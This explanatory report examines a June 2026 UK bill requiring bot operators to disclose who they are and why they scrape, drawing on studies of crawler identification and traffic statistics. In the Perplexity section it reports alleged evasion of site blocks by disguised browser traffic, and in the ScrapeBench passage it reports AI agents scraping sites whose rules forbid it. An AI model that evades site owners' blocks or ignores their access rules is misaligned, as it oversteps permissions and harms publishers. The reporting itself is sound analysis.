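# The UK news industry's campaign for a law against deceptive AI scraping

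## What the news industry backed in June 2026, and why

The Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill is a proposed UK law about bots, the programs that request web pages automatically. It would require anyone whose bot copies content from UK websites to say who they are and what they want the content for. Damian Hinds, the Conservative MP for East Hampshire, presented it to the House of Commons on Wednesday 17 June 2026, and the official record, Hansard (2026), lists nine other MPs as supporters. Presentation is a formality without a debate, and MPs had only the bill's title and a one-sentence description. Out-Law's *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, still found no text on Parliament's website when it was written.

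The News Media Association (NMA), the trade body for UK news publishers, announced its support the next day in a statement that the trade magazine InPublishing ran at length as *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites*. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026), published on 24 June by the news-industry publication Press Gazette, reported that Hinds was working with the NMA to draft the bill. The industry was endorsing a proposal it had helped to write, so the NMA's assurance to bot operators that disclosure would be little burden to them is not an independent assessment. Like most bills from MPs who are not ministers, this one is unlikely to become law unless the government supports it.

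Hinds has held several government posts, including education secretary and, by June 2022, minister for security and borders (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Bill Debate*, 2022). He now sits on the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee. He has tried to legislate on the internet before, from the backbenches, but an election cut that attempt short. He describes it in *Damian's proposed Internet (protection of children) Private Member's Bill*, where he also recalls his time as education secretary.

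The News Media Association (NMA) was formed in November 2014, when the Newspaper Society merged with the Newspaper Publishers Association. It puts the sector it represents at £4 billion, with 45.9 million adult readers a month. Its members control it through committees and publish around 900 titles, by the count in its *NMA Response to Ofcom’s Consultation on its proposed Plan of Work 2025/26*. An older NMA letter to Ofcom, the communications regulator, gave examples ranging from The Times and The Guardian to the Kent Messenger and the Monmouthshire Beacon. A national paper may have lawyers and engineers to spare for dealing with deceptive scraping, but a small weekly probably does not. The NMA's new chief executive, Theo Bamber, was due to arrive from the Music Publishers' Association on 18 May, a month before the bill, according to InPublishing's *NMA appoints Theo Bamber as next chief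 executive*.

The idea of a register predates the bill. In January 2026 Pete Wishart, later one of the bill's nine supporters, asked a minister whether the government would consider a "bot register" to protect news from unauthorised scraping (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, 2026). Registration of operators is the first item in the bill's official description, but neither Hinds nor Bamber mentioned it in their June statements.

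### Bots, crawlers and scraping

A bot can be as small as a script that checks one page every morning for a price change. A crawler is a bot that goes through many pages systematically, usually by following links from one page to the next. Scraping is the automatic copying of content or data from websites, whether by a crawler across a million pages or by a simpler bot on one. The operator is the person or company that runs the bot. A different company may use the text, because some firms scrape to sell what they collect.

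These techniques are not disreputable in themselves, and newspapers use them too. *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) cites a Pulitzer-winning investigation by the Wall Street Journal in 2022. Its reporters relied on scraping to analyse more than 31,000 financial disclosures by senior US officials, and found that nearly a quarter of federal officials had traded stock in industries their agencies regulated.

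The publishers object to some of the ways other people use the copies. Three uses matter for the bill: search indexing, training and retrieval. Suppose a reporter on a weekly paper spends an evening at a council meeting and writes up a vote to close the town's swimming pool. The paper puts the story on its website, where advertising and a few subscriptions pay for the reporter's time.

Search indexing means copying pages to build the catalogue a search engine uses to answer queries. A crawler copies the pool story, and the next day a resident who searches for the pool sees the headline and a link. If she follows the link, the paper can show her an advertisement and may eventually sell her a subscription. Publishers have mostly been happy to let search engines copy their pages in return for such visits, and many work hard to appear near the top of the results.

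In training, a developer uses copied text to build an AI model. The pool story becomes a tiny part of a huge body of writing, from which the model learns patterns of language and some facts. No resident skips the paper's website that week because of it. The paper loses a fee it might have charged for the use of its archive, but for one story that fee would be minute. It would be significant only for decades of back issues, or for hundreds of titles bargaining together. A model trained last year also contains no information about last night's vote, so a model that relies on training alone is a poor substitute for a local paper.

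Retrieval fills that gap by fetching pages so that an AI system can answer a user's question from them. The resident asks an AI assistant whether the pool is closing, a bot fetches the story, and the assistant tells her the result of the vote in two sentences. She may see a link to the paper, but she already has what she wanted. The loss occurs while the story is fresh and people are looking for it, and it can recur with every person who asks.

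Hinds's argument about local papers mostly concerns this last use. After he presented the bill, the Alton Herald, a paper in his part of Hampshire, printed remarks in which he said that local journalism depends on people visiting publishers' websites, where advertising and subscriptions fund reporters who cover courts and councils. When an unidentified bot copies a report and an AI assistant reproduces the information, readers may never reach the original, and the publisher earns nothing from work it has paid for. In its announcement, the NMA made the same point and said that publishers had already seen significant falls in traffic, but it gave no figures.

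This seems to describe accurately how a paper loses a visit, but it is less clear how much of the loss comes from bots being anonymous. If the assistant's developer had declared its bot openly, the resident would have got the same two sentences and the paper would still have lost the visit. Knowing a bot's name helps the paper only if it then refuses the bot or charges for access. Hinds seems to accept this. He told the paper that his bill "would not solve every challenge facing local journalism".

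The example also shows why the bill would require scrapers to state their purpose as well as their name. The three uses can look identical to a publisher at the moment of copying, because each involves a request for a page. A paper that wants search visitors but no unpaid AI use has to know which use a request is for, and a company that runs both a search engine and an AI assistant may want the page for both. Some publishers were already trying to separate these uses by contract. *Publishers versus bots* (Ponsford, 2026), published the day after Hinds presented his bill, described how Candr Media, the publisher of Trusted Reviews, had become one of the first to write "search-only contracts" into its website's terms and conditions. The hope, as Tobitt explained, is to invoice scrapers for each article they take without a long court fight over copyright, though publishers would need to know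 whom to invoice.

### No name and a false name

The word "deceptive" in Press Gazette's headline strictly fits only some of the scraping the bill covers. Some operators send out bots that don't indicate who runs them or why. Others deceive by giving their bots a false identity: Tobitt mentions scrapers that pose as human readers or as one of Google's bots. The NMA complained about both practices in its announcement, and Hinds's rule would cover both because it would require every operator within its scope to disclose, including those that have never lied.

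Bots that don't identify themselves and bots that use a false identity cause publishers different problems. A publisher can block all automated traffic that doesn't identify itself, although this shuts out some archivists and researchers along with the AI companies. A bot that passes for a person is harder to block, because any filter strict enough to stop it may also block paying readers. A bot that uses Google's name gets in unless someone checks its identity, because publishers want to appear in Google's search results.

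There is also a moral difference between leaving a bot unidentified and disguising it, which critics of similar proposals in the United States have stressed. Bailey and Vartanian accept that newsrooms face a surge of automated traffic and call their grievance legitimate, but urge policymakers not to treat anonymity as wrong in itself. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, lists people with ordinary reasons not to identify an automated tool, including journalists investigating a website without alerting its owner and lawyers gathering evidence. Some of those tools would presumably have to look like a normal visitor to be useful, so even disguise can be defended. The American bill that Brown discusses has a separate prohibition on making a bot appear human for use with generative AI. Hinds's stated principle doesn't separate the two,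 because it starts from a duty to disclose, which a bot's operator would also breach by staying silent.

### The case for making operators identify themselves

Hinds and Bamber both argued that a publisher cannot block or bargain with someone it cannot identify. To charge for access, a publisher must be able to refuse one company while admitting another, which requires telling them apart. Bamber said that publishers had watched unidentified bots take their journalism for years, and had no say in how it was used because they did not know who was responsible. He said the bill would give publishers the right to see who wants access and then negotiate on their own terms.

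The News Media Association (NMA) sees disclosure as a step towards payment. Its standing position, set out in *AI & Copyright*, is that nobody should use copyright works without permission or fair remuneration, and that licensing should be the default for AI developers. The bill would not establish either principle, but it would supply information that a licensing market could use. The bosses of eight national newspapers also asked for transparency when they wrote to the Prime Minister in October, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*.

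Hinds made his own case later that summer in *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses* (2026), an article for the parliamentary magazine The House. He asked readers to imagine a warehouse where unmarked vans pull up every day and the drivers break in, clear the shelves and sell the goods. He argued that website owners should have the same basic control over who comes in as high street shopkeepers, and he presented the bill as a way of enforcing property rights. The comparison is loose, because a scraped article is still on the website afterwards. The publisher may have lost a visit or a licence fee, plus the cost of serving the page. Someone willing to steal would also be unlikely to identify himself just because the law required it.

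Hinds had a partial answer to that last difficulty. He wrote that many website owners now feel pushed into blocking all non-human traffic. If honest operators stood out, owners could let them in and block the rest, and openness would become the best way to reach the content. This could well work on operators who are careless about labelling or who would gain from a good reputation. It would do much less about bots that already get in by posing as readers, and Hinds wrote in the same article that disguised bots routinely get round attempts to block them. A disclosure rule would work against those bots only if somebody could catch and punish their operators.

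He also took care to present the measure as one that would help businesses generally. The article describes online retailers whose sites crash when bots collect prices, and travel companies whose customers cannot book flights because bots have put them in their baskets. The NMA's announcement also mentioned shops and cultural institutions. This gives more organisations a reason to support the bill, though their aims differ. A retailer wants to identify bots so it can keep price-checkers out, while a newspaper hopes to sell their operators a licence.

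Hinds said in June that the bill "doesn't seek to regulate AI models or dictate behaviour". According to a press release that the law firm Wiggin quotes in *Automated Bots*, the bill would also not change copyright law or determine how automated software may use data. The release said that many big search and AI companies already identify themselves, and that the bill was aimed mainly at operators who do not. On the information available in June, the claim about models holds up, because the duty would fall on whoever runs a bot and developers could still build any model they liked. Developers would still be affected if publishers used the new information to refuse them access or charge them, as Hinds plainly hoped publishers would. But the press release's point about companies that already identify themselves also implies a limit on what the bill could do for the local paper and its swimming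 pool. If the AI assistant's bot already gives its operator's name and a truthful purpose, the paper has most of what the bill promises, and the reader may still not come.

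## How crawlers identify themselves, and how some hide

When a reader's phone or an AI company's crawler requests a story from a newspaper's website, the newspaper's server receives a short message. The message names the page requested and includes a user agent, a line of text in which the browser or bot identifies itself. It comes from an internet address, the number to which the server sends its response. The server has little other information to use in choosing that response.

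The sender of a request can put anything in the user agent. An internet address is much harder to fake, because a page sent to a false address never reaches whoever asked for it. Anyone can look up which network an address belongs to, such as a broadband provider or a cloud company that rents out computers by the hour, but usually only that company knows which customer was using the address.

A well-behaved crawler first requests robots.txt, a file in which the newspaper lists bots by name and sets out which pages each may visit. Web developers devised the format in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a technical standards body, published a formal version in 2022. The file can't block a bot, so the bot's operator decides whether to obey it. The newspaper also has to know a bot's name before it can write a rule for that bot alone. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the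 million most popular websites used robots.txt to ban GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, from all their pages, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Among the top thousand, the share was 25.2%. Only 4.0% of the million banned Google's search crawler.

A publisher can refuse one use of its text and allow another only if the crawler's operator gives each use its own name. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect text for training and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages when answering a user's question. Other names cover several uses. Amazon uses Amazonbot to improve products such as Alexa and may also train AI models on what it collects, according to a list in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025). Google lets websites keep their text out of its Gemini models by disallowing the name Google-Extended in robots.txt. No bot visits under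 that name, so the paper's records can't show whether Google has kept to the rule. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment, notes that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from mixed-use bots. A publisher that blocks one of these bots to keep its text out of training may also drop out of search results.

The server then sends the page, refuses the request, sets a test that a real browser should pass, or asks for payment. Many publishers leave this decision to a company such as Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors. The network's default settings can then matter more than anything the publisher writes in robots.txt. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI agents, reports that one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents from ad-supported pages on new domains by default.

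### An invented morning's log

Here is part of the kind of log the paper's server might keep. The internet addresses come from ranges reserved for examples, and the user agents are shortened.

| Time | Internet address | Page requested | User agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:58:01 | 192.0.2.14 | /robots.txt | ExampleAIBot |
| 06:58:02 | 192.0.2.14 | /news/pool-vote | ExampleAIBot |
| 07:03:40 | 198.51.100.77 | /news/pool-vote | Googlebot |
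| 07:03:41 | 198.51.100.77 | /news/bin-collections | Googlebot |
| 07:11:25 | 203.0.113.9 | /news/pool-vote | Chrome on a Mac |

ExampleAIBot downloaded the site's rules for crawlers, then a page they allow. If its operator publicly lists 192.0.2.14 among the addresses it uses, the newspaper can be fairly confident which company sent the bot, and can block the company or quote it a price. But the newspaper must rely on the company's own account of how it will use the text.

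The visitor calling itself Googlebot came from a small hosting company and failed the check that Google recommends. The paper can conclude that this isn't Google's crawler and block it without disappearing from Google's results, but it still doesn't know who sent the crawler.

A visitor that identifies itself as Chrome and comes from a home broadband connection may well be a person who lives there. If it took the text but none of the photographs or scripts, which Chrome normally loads by itself, the paper would have grounds for suspicion, though some readers turn scripts and pictures off. The paper would have a stronger case if the same address had opened forty stories in a minute. But a scraper that sends each request through a different home connection can make forty requests look like forty readers opening one story each.

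### What a check can prove

Checking a visitor's IP address against a published list is simple, and a match is good evidence of who it is if the list is accurate. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method's weak points. Many bot operators rent their machines from cloud companies. The cloud company publishes the addresses as its own and the operator publishes them again, but little connects the operator's list to the business renting the machines. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but this is slow and expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner.

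Another check uses the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. A reverse lookup finds the name listed for an address, which for a genuine Google crawler is under one of Google's domains. But whoever controls a block of addresses can list any name for them, including Google's, so a careful site then looks up the name to see whether it leads back to the same address. An impostor fails this step because only Google controls where names under its domains lead. The check works only for operators that have set up such names, and passing it doesn't show what the operator will do with the page.

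Some scrapers pose as well-known bots. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) examined visits to 36 websites at the researchers' university and found that 99.62% of requests in Googlebot's name came from one Google network. The other 33 requests, out of 9,103, came from networks with no obvious connection to Google, including hosting companies and foreign telecoms firms. The researchers flagged 18 well-known bots with this pattern, though they could not prove that any particular request was false. The university had filtered out some impostors before the researchers saw the traffic, so their counts are probably too low.

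Cryptographic signatures would give publishers a firmer check. An IETF working group is developing a method called Web Bot Auth, and Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote its current draft. A bot's operator creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls. For each request, the bot uses the private key to sign at least the name of the website it is visiting, and sends the signature with the public key's web address and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key and uses it to test the signature, which passes only if it was made with the private key.

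A valid signature therefore proves that somebody holding a key published at that web address signed the request. Meunier and Major say explicitly that it doesn't establish who runs the bot, whether the bot is benign or whether the website has authorised it. A scraper could register a new domain, sign every request correctly and abandon the domain a week later. Someone who captures a signed request might also reuse it on the same website until it expires, which is why the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The method would suit a publisher that has a deal with an AI company and wants to recognise the company's bot wherever it comes from, but it wouldn't help identify a bot that doesn't sign its requests.

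The draft also lets an operator sign a statement of what it intends to do, which is close to what Hinds wants operators to disclose. The signature would make it hard for the operator to later deny having made the statement, but would not ensure that the statement is true.

Web Bot Auth is unfinished. The current draft dates from 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. The explainer *web-bot-auth* lists 30 April 2026 as the target for sending the main specifications to the IETF's steering group, so the work is running late. But Cloudflare already verifies Web Bot Auth signatures for its customers, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was signing requests by August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025).

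Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose an alternative that would let a site separate wanted bots from unwanted ones, and limit how often they visit, without tying a request to a specific sender. This could protect investigators and researchers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, but it would be of little use to a publisher that wants to know whom to bill.

### Disguises, and what gives them away

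An operator who wants to hide a bot usually starts with a false user agent. Most websites cannot tell which AI service is behind a visitor that appears to be Chrome, but Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found a way in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. Between September and November 2026, they asked AI services about pages on two websites they ran, and added a different tag to the page addresses they gave each service. The tag showed which service had sent a visitor, whatever user agent the visitor gave.

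OpenAI and Anthropic used their own bots' names. Requests from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, were labelled as Safari or Chrome on a Mac, so a publisher couldn't recognise them by name in its log. There was a median of six requests for every question, and they came from more than a thousand networks. The researchers checked 100 at random and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, so a publisher that blocked every data centre would have let most of them in. The study doesn't establish how xAI came to use so many networks, or whether it meant to deceive anyone.

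Scrapers value household internet connections because website owners are reluctant to block them. Firms sell access to large pools of these connections, which they sometimes build by paying people to install software that relays other people's traffic, or by hiding that software in an app. The scraper's requests then appear to come from the household's IP address. If a website owner blocks that address, they may lose a subscriber, and the scraper's next request comes from a different address.

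A crawler that only fakes its user agent is fairly easy to detect. Chen and colleagues found no sign that any of the fetchers they tested through the companies' developer interfaces, including xAI's, ran the scripts in a page, so a test that requires a visitor to run a script should catch them. An automated browser can pass this test because it is a real browser operated by a program. It can run the scripts, load the pictures and scroll down the page.

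Companies that sell protection against bots therefore combine several clues, such as the visitor's IP address, the pattern of visits and small technical details in how the connection begins, to estimate the probability that a visitor is a bot. The publisher has to choose how sure it wants to be before it blocks a visitor.

### When someone else does the fetching

An AI company can also buy a paper's text from a scraper instead of visiting the site itself. Chris Dicker, who runs Candr Media, gave Ponsford the names of ten bots on Trusted Reviews, including Bright Data and Exa. Ponsford said they appeared to be third-party scrapers that sell content on to AI companies. Dicker's own records can't confirm this, because his server doesn't record any later sale.

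Identifying a crawler may not reveal who ends up using the material it copies. Suppose a scraper copies a newspaper story once and sells it to five companies. The newspaper's log shows one visit, and even if the scraper gives its true name, the log doesn't identify the buyers. Signatures don't help, because they apply to the request and not to the copy. A duty to declare would have to cover resale to reach the buyers.

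Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, traced some of these routes by working back from chatbots' answers. They built 20 websites about invented people and businesses and gave each visiting bot a different version of the facts. One bot might read that a person came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. A chatbot that answered "New York" had probably got its information, directly or indirectly, from the bot that was told New York. The researchers ignored single matches, which could be coincidence, and got usable results for 18 chatbots.

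Six of the 18 chatbots repeated facts that the sites had served to visitors with ordinary browser user agents. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to rotate through a long list of such user agents. Ten chatbots repeated facts that the sites had served only to the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or Brave, a smaller search engine. Some of these ten belong to the search company whose crawler was served the facts, but others don't. Claude's use of Brave was public knowledge, but the researchers found no public documentation for the Google material in answers from Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen. The crawlers' network addresses indicated that they really belonged to the search engines, so the chatbots were presumably working from search results.

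Search engines can thus act as intermediaries, as scrapers do, without needing a disguise. Our local paper wants Googlebot to visit. If an unrelated chatbot then uses Google's results, the paper may be able to stop it only by leaving Google, which it can hardly do without. The paper also can't count how often its articles are used. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each kept copies of pages and used them to answer other customers' questions without requesting the pages again. A publisher that charges for each visit would be paid once, however many people received the answer.

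Seiden's team also tried to withdraw their material by taking ten of the sites offline and banning all bots from the other ten in robots.txt. Twelve of the 18 chatbots went on repeating facts from both groups of sites. The bots could have copied everything beforehand, so this doesn't show that they ignored the ban. But a publisher who learns a bot's identity only after it has copied a site may be too late to get the text back.

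### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Cloudflare's post praising OpenAI for signing its requests was mainly an accusation against Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions from web pages. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their websites after they had banned its bots in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared user agents. In August 2025 Cloudflare published the results of a test in which its staff bought new domains, kept them out of search engines, banned all bots and blocked Perplexity's known crawlers. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave details of their content.

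According to Cloudflare, Perplexity first tried its declared bot and, when a site blocked it, sent requests that looked like Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between networks. Cloudflare put the declared traffic at 20 to 25 million requests a day and the disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million, across tens of thousands of domains. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

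Perplexity rejected the analysis. It said Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a firm that rents out automated browsers, and that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service (TechRadar, *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*). In a passage quoted by the blog Daring Fireball (2025), Perplexity complained that Cloudflare had concealed its methods and suggested that Cloudflare might simply have wanted publicity. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it stood to gain from the story.

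Perplexity may be right about the volume. Cloudflare's estimate depends on its own technique for recognising disguised traffic, which it described only as a mixture of machine learning and network signals. But the test on the new domains doesn't depend on that estimate. Somebody fetched pages that had never been publicised, and Perplexity could then describe their contents. Cloudflare also reported that the answers became vaguer once it blocked the disguised visitor. The visits may have come from a browser Perplexity had rented, in which case each company would be partly right.

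Later evidence doesn't settle the charge. In their 2026 experiment, Seiden and colleagues traced Perplexity's answers to its declared crawler and to Googlebot, and found no disguised browser. But they banned bots only in robots.txt and didn't actually block them. Cloudflare had said the disguise appeared after a block.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) also made an argument of principle, contrasting AI assistants with the early web's automated bots, which indexed sites under rules set by the sites' owners. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, the company argued that an assistant visits a page because a user has asked a question and it lacks the information to answer. On this view, the assistant is more like a browser than a crawler, and nobody expects browsers to check robots.txt.

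This argument has some merit, since the resident could have opened the page herself. But she would then have seen the newspaper's advertisements, and the newspaper wants to keep such visits. Even if robots.txt doesn't apply to assistants, that doesn't justify making an assistant look like Chrome after a website has refused it by name. A similar question has reached the American courts. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court set aside a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to identify the agent in its user-agent string.

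### Do bots obey robots.txt?

The most detailed test of whether bots obey robots.txt comes from the same university study that found the false Googlebots. Kim and colleagues collected about 3.9 million requests to the 36 websites over 40 days in early 2025, and identified 130 bots that named themselves. On one busy site they changed robots.txt every two weeks. They started with almost no restrictions, then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then allowed most bots into only one part of the site, and finally banned most bots altogether. They exempted eight bots, mainly from search engines, from the last two rules.

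Average compliance fell from 62% for the waiting time to 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the full one. Under the full ban, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazonbot all scored 100%, meaning that they requested nothing except robots.txt. PerplexityBot scored 20% and Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, about 3%. Applebot scored 4%, although Apple had promised that it would respect robots.txt. In the full-ban experiment, 15 of the 47 bots didn't request robots.txt at all.

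These scores are a rough guide, because they come from one site and an impostor's requests count against the bot it imitates. They also cover only bots with recognisable names. Of more than 19,000 user agents in the full records, 405 belonged to known bots. The researchers could not score a bot that passed as a reader, so the good results for GPTBot and ClaudeBot are weak evidence about scraping in disguise.

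OpenAI's practice seems to have changed since then. In that study ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages for users' questions, complied completely with the full ban. Cloudflare got the same result in August 2025 and cited it as an example for Perplexity to follow. But when Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT-User in autumn 2026, it never requested robots.txt. OpenAI now tells website owners that the rules may not apply, because a person starts each visit. Perplexity made much the same argument. Anthropic makes no such exception, and its Claude-User bot had read the file within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. A bot can't deliberately follow rules it hasn't read, but the experiment measured only whether bots read the rules, not whether they would have broken them, because the test sites allowed all bots everywhere.

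Ordinary users can now scrape websites too, by instructing an AI agent. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested agents built on six AI models by telling them to scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit it, either in robots.txt or in their terms of service. When given a plain instruction, Grok refrained most often, 11% of the time, and the other five hardly ever did. Agents that looked up the rules first usually scraped the sites anyway.

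The agents complied more often when the researchers pasted the rules into the instruction and warned that breaking them might be illegal. Claude's compliance rose to 86% and GPT's to 61%, while Qwen's reached only 14%. Few people who want a page copied will add the rules and a warning themselves. The models tested were from early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may act differently.

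The benchmark is strict, because fetching a single front page counts as a violation. Of the 1,626 websites, 1,024 prohibited scraping only in their terms of service, so an agent that checked robots.txt on those sites would have found no prohibition. The researchers gave similar tasks to 180 people, who complied with the sites' rules about as rarely as the agents did.

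## How much undeclared scraping there is

The tests with planted facts and tagged links showed that some AI services get pages through visitors that look like ordinary readers, but not how common this is across the web. The campaign has relied on two figures for that. In the announcement InPublishing ran in June, the NMA said that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic for the first time and that 99% of bot traffic was "unwanted or unverifiable by the website owner". In August, Hinds wrote in The House that website owners "cannot identify or verify" 99% of the bots that try to access their sites.

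### What Fastly counted

The 99% comes from Fastly, an American company that delivers web pages for its customers and sells them protection against bots. Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) covers trillions of requests made in a single month, January 2026, to its customers' web applications and APIs, which let other software interact with a website. Fastly attributed 51% of requests to people, 48% to "unwanted" bots and 1% to "wanted" ones. Unwanted bots made about 99% of bot requests.

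Fastly keeps its own list of wanted bots, which it considers legitimate and usually helpful to websites, such as search crawlers and monitoring tools. The list includes GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, which many publishers would like to keep off their sites. Fastly defines unwanted bots as automation that gives a website no business value. These include price scrapers, scanners looking for security holes, programs that break into people's accounts, bots that use another bot's name, and API clients (programs that fetch data through an API) that Fastly can't verify. A researcher's crawler that truthfully named its operator could presumably be classed as unwanted because Fastly hadn't listed it.

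The wording first became less accurate at Fastly itself. One summary in its report equates the 1% of bot traffic that is wanted with the share that is verifiable. In a post on the company's blog, *Nearly Half the Web Isn't Human*, King and Griffeth (2026) called the other 99% "unwanted or unverifiable". Tobitt and the NMA used the same phrase, and the NMA added "by the website owner", although Fastly had sorted the traffic using its own list. Hinds then dropped "unwanted", leaving the much stronger claim that owners don't know who 99% of bots are. He also wrote of 99% of bots, but Fastly had counted requests, and one bot can make millions of them.

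Publishers who pay for help can identify some of the bots Hinds had in mind. Ponsford reported that Dicker of Trusted Reviews uses Cloudflare and TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to publishers' pages, to catalogue the bots that scrape the site.

Fastly also published separate figures for publishing. Compared with the average across all its customers, publishers had 14% more human traffic, 22% less unwanted bot traffic and 587% more wanted bot traffic. Applying these differences to the overall percentages suggests that people made about 58% of requests to publishers, unwanted bots 37% and wanted bots 4% or 5%. Unwanted bots would then account for about 89% of publishers' bot traffic. Roughly one bot request in nine would come from a bot on Fastly's list, compared with about one in a hundred across all customers.

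The 99% figure is also higher than Fastly's earlier results. Fastly's *Commerce Industry Attacks Double* (2025) put bots at 37% of traffic in the first quarter of 2025 and classed 89% of that bot traffic as unwanted. For the third quarter, Fastly reported that bots made up 29% of all traffic and unwanted bots about 25%, so the unwanted share of bot traffic was around 86%. By January, wanted bots had fallen from about 4% of all traffic to 1% or less. Search engines and AI companies seem unlikely to have cut their crawling that sharply within a few months, so a change in Fastly's sample or in how it classifies bots may explain part of the jump.

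### A thousand requests

Suppose Fastly's overall percentages applied to our local paper, and its server received 1,000 requests one morning. One visit can produce several requests, because opening the pool story also loads its photographs and scripts.

Out of every 1,000 requests, people would make 510 and bots 490. About 485 of the bot requests would be unwanted and 5 wanted. Fastly classes 8% of wanted bot traffic as AI, so the AI bots on its list would make about four requests in every 10,000.

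Any undeclared AI scraping would mostly be among the 485 requests, but Fastly doesn't say how much there is. Perhaps 300 are attempts to log in with stolen passwords, 160 are security scans and 25 come from a firm that copies stories to sell to AI companies. Or perhaps 400 come from such firms. Fastly would report 99% in both cases, so its figure is consistent with almost no AI scraping and with AI scrapers making nearly half of all requests to the site.

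The difference matters for the bill, which targets bots that copy content. Someone trying stolen passwords isn't copying the news.

### Have bots overtaken people?

Fastly's 49% is just short of a majority, so the NMA must have taken its other claim from elsewhere. The likely source is Cloudflare. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced on 3 June 2026, two weeks before Hinds presented the bill, that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic for the first time. Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) puts the bot share at 57.2% of requests for HTML, the file that contains a web page's text and structure.

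Bots' share is much lower when Cloudflare counts every kind of request, not just those for HTML. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which compiles Cloudflare's public data, puts the share at 35.5% between July and September 2026. The gap probably arises because a reader's browser may add dozens of requests for pictures and scripts to each page, while many scrapers take only the HTML. A publisher worried about copied articles has good reason to prefer the HTML count. But Hinds wrote that bots account for more than half of "all internet traffic", which Cloudflare's broader count contradicts.

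The claim that this first happened in June is also doubtful. People made 43.5% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*, so bots already made the majority. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the French security company Thales dates the crossover to 2023. Thales put bots at 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025 and "bad bots" at 40%, according to *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (Ticong, 2026). By Thales's figures, about three-quarters of bot traffic was bad, compared with the 99% that Fastly calls unwanted.

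| Company | What it counted | Period | Bots' share | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastly (Fastly) | Requests to customers' applications and APIs | January 2026 | 49% | Page delivery, bot protection |
| Cloudflare (Hello Partner) | Requests for HTML | June 2026 | 57.2% | Page delivery, bot protection, tools for charging AI bots |
| Cloudflare (TechnologyChecker) | All web requests | July to September 2026 | 35.5% | As above |
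| Thales (Ticong) | Traffic it observed | 2025 | 53% | Security, including bot protection |

All three companies earn money from websites that worry about bots. Their counts may still be accurate, but each company chooses what to count and how to classify it, and outsiders can't check the classifications. The results can also shift without any change in behaviour. Cloudflare's worldwide bot share rose by about two percentage points on 24 September 2026, and also jumped that day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had changed what it classifies as automated.

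Detection systems make mistakes in both directions. Osmonbekov notes that they often miss AI-driven browsers that behave like people, and cites a University of Bamberg study in which they wrongly flagged 7% to 15% of real traffic. If Fastly made errors at that rate, it would count between 36 and 77 of our paper's 510 human requests as bots, far more than the handful of requests from wanted bots.

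### The AI bots that companies can recognise

More direct evidence about AI bots mostly covers those that identify themselves or that detection companies have learned to recognise. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports that AI bots made 4.2% of HTML requests on its network in 2025. It lists Googlebot separately, at 4.5%, because Google uses it for both search and AI training. Other bots made 47.9% of HTML requests, so AI bots made about 7% of all bot requests for HTML, or 15% with Googlebot included. Cloudflare would have counted a disguised AI scraper among the other bots if it recognised it as a bot, and among humans if it didn't.

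TechnologyChecker gives a much higher AI share, 33.8% of bot traffic in June 2026. It seems to count only bots that Cloudflare has verified, since it compares that share with 26.8% for search crawlers.

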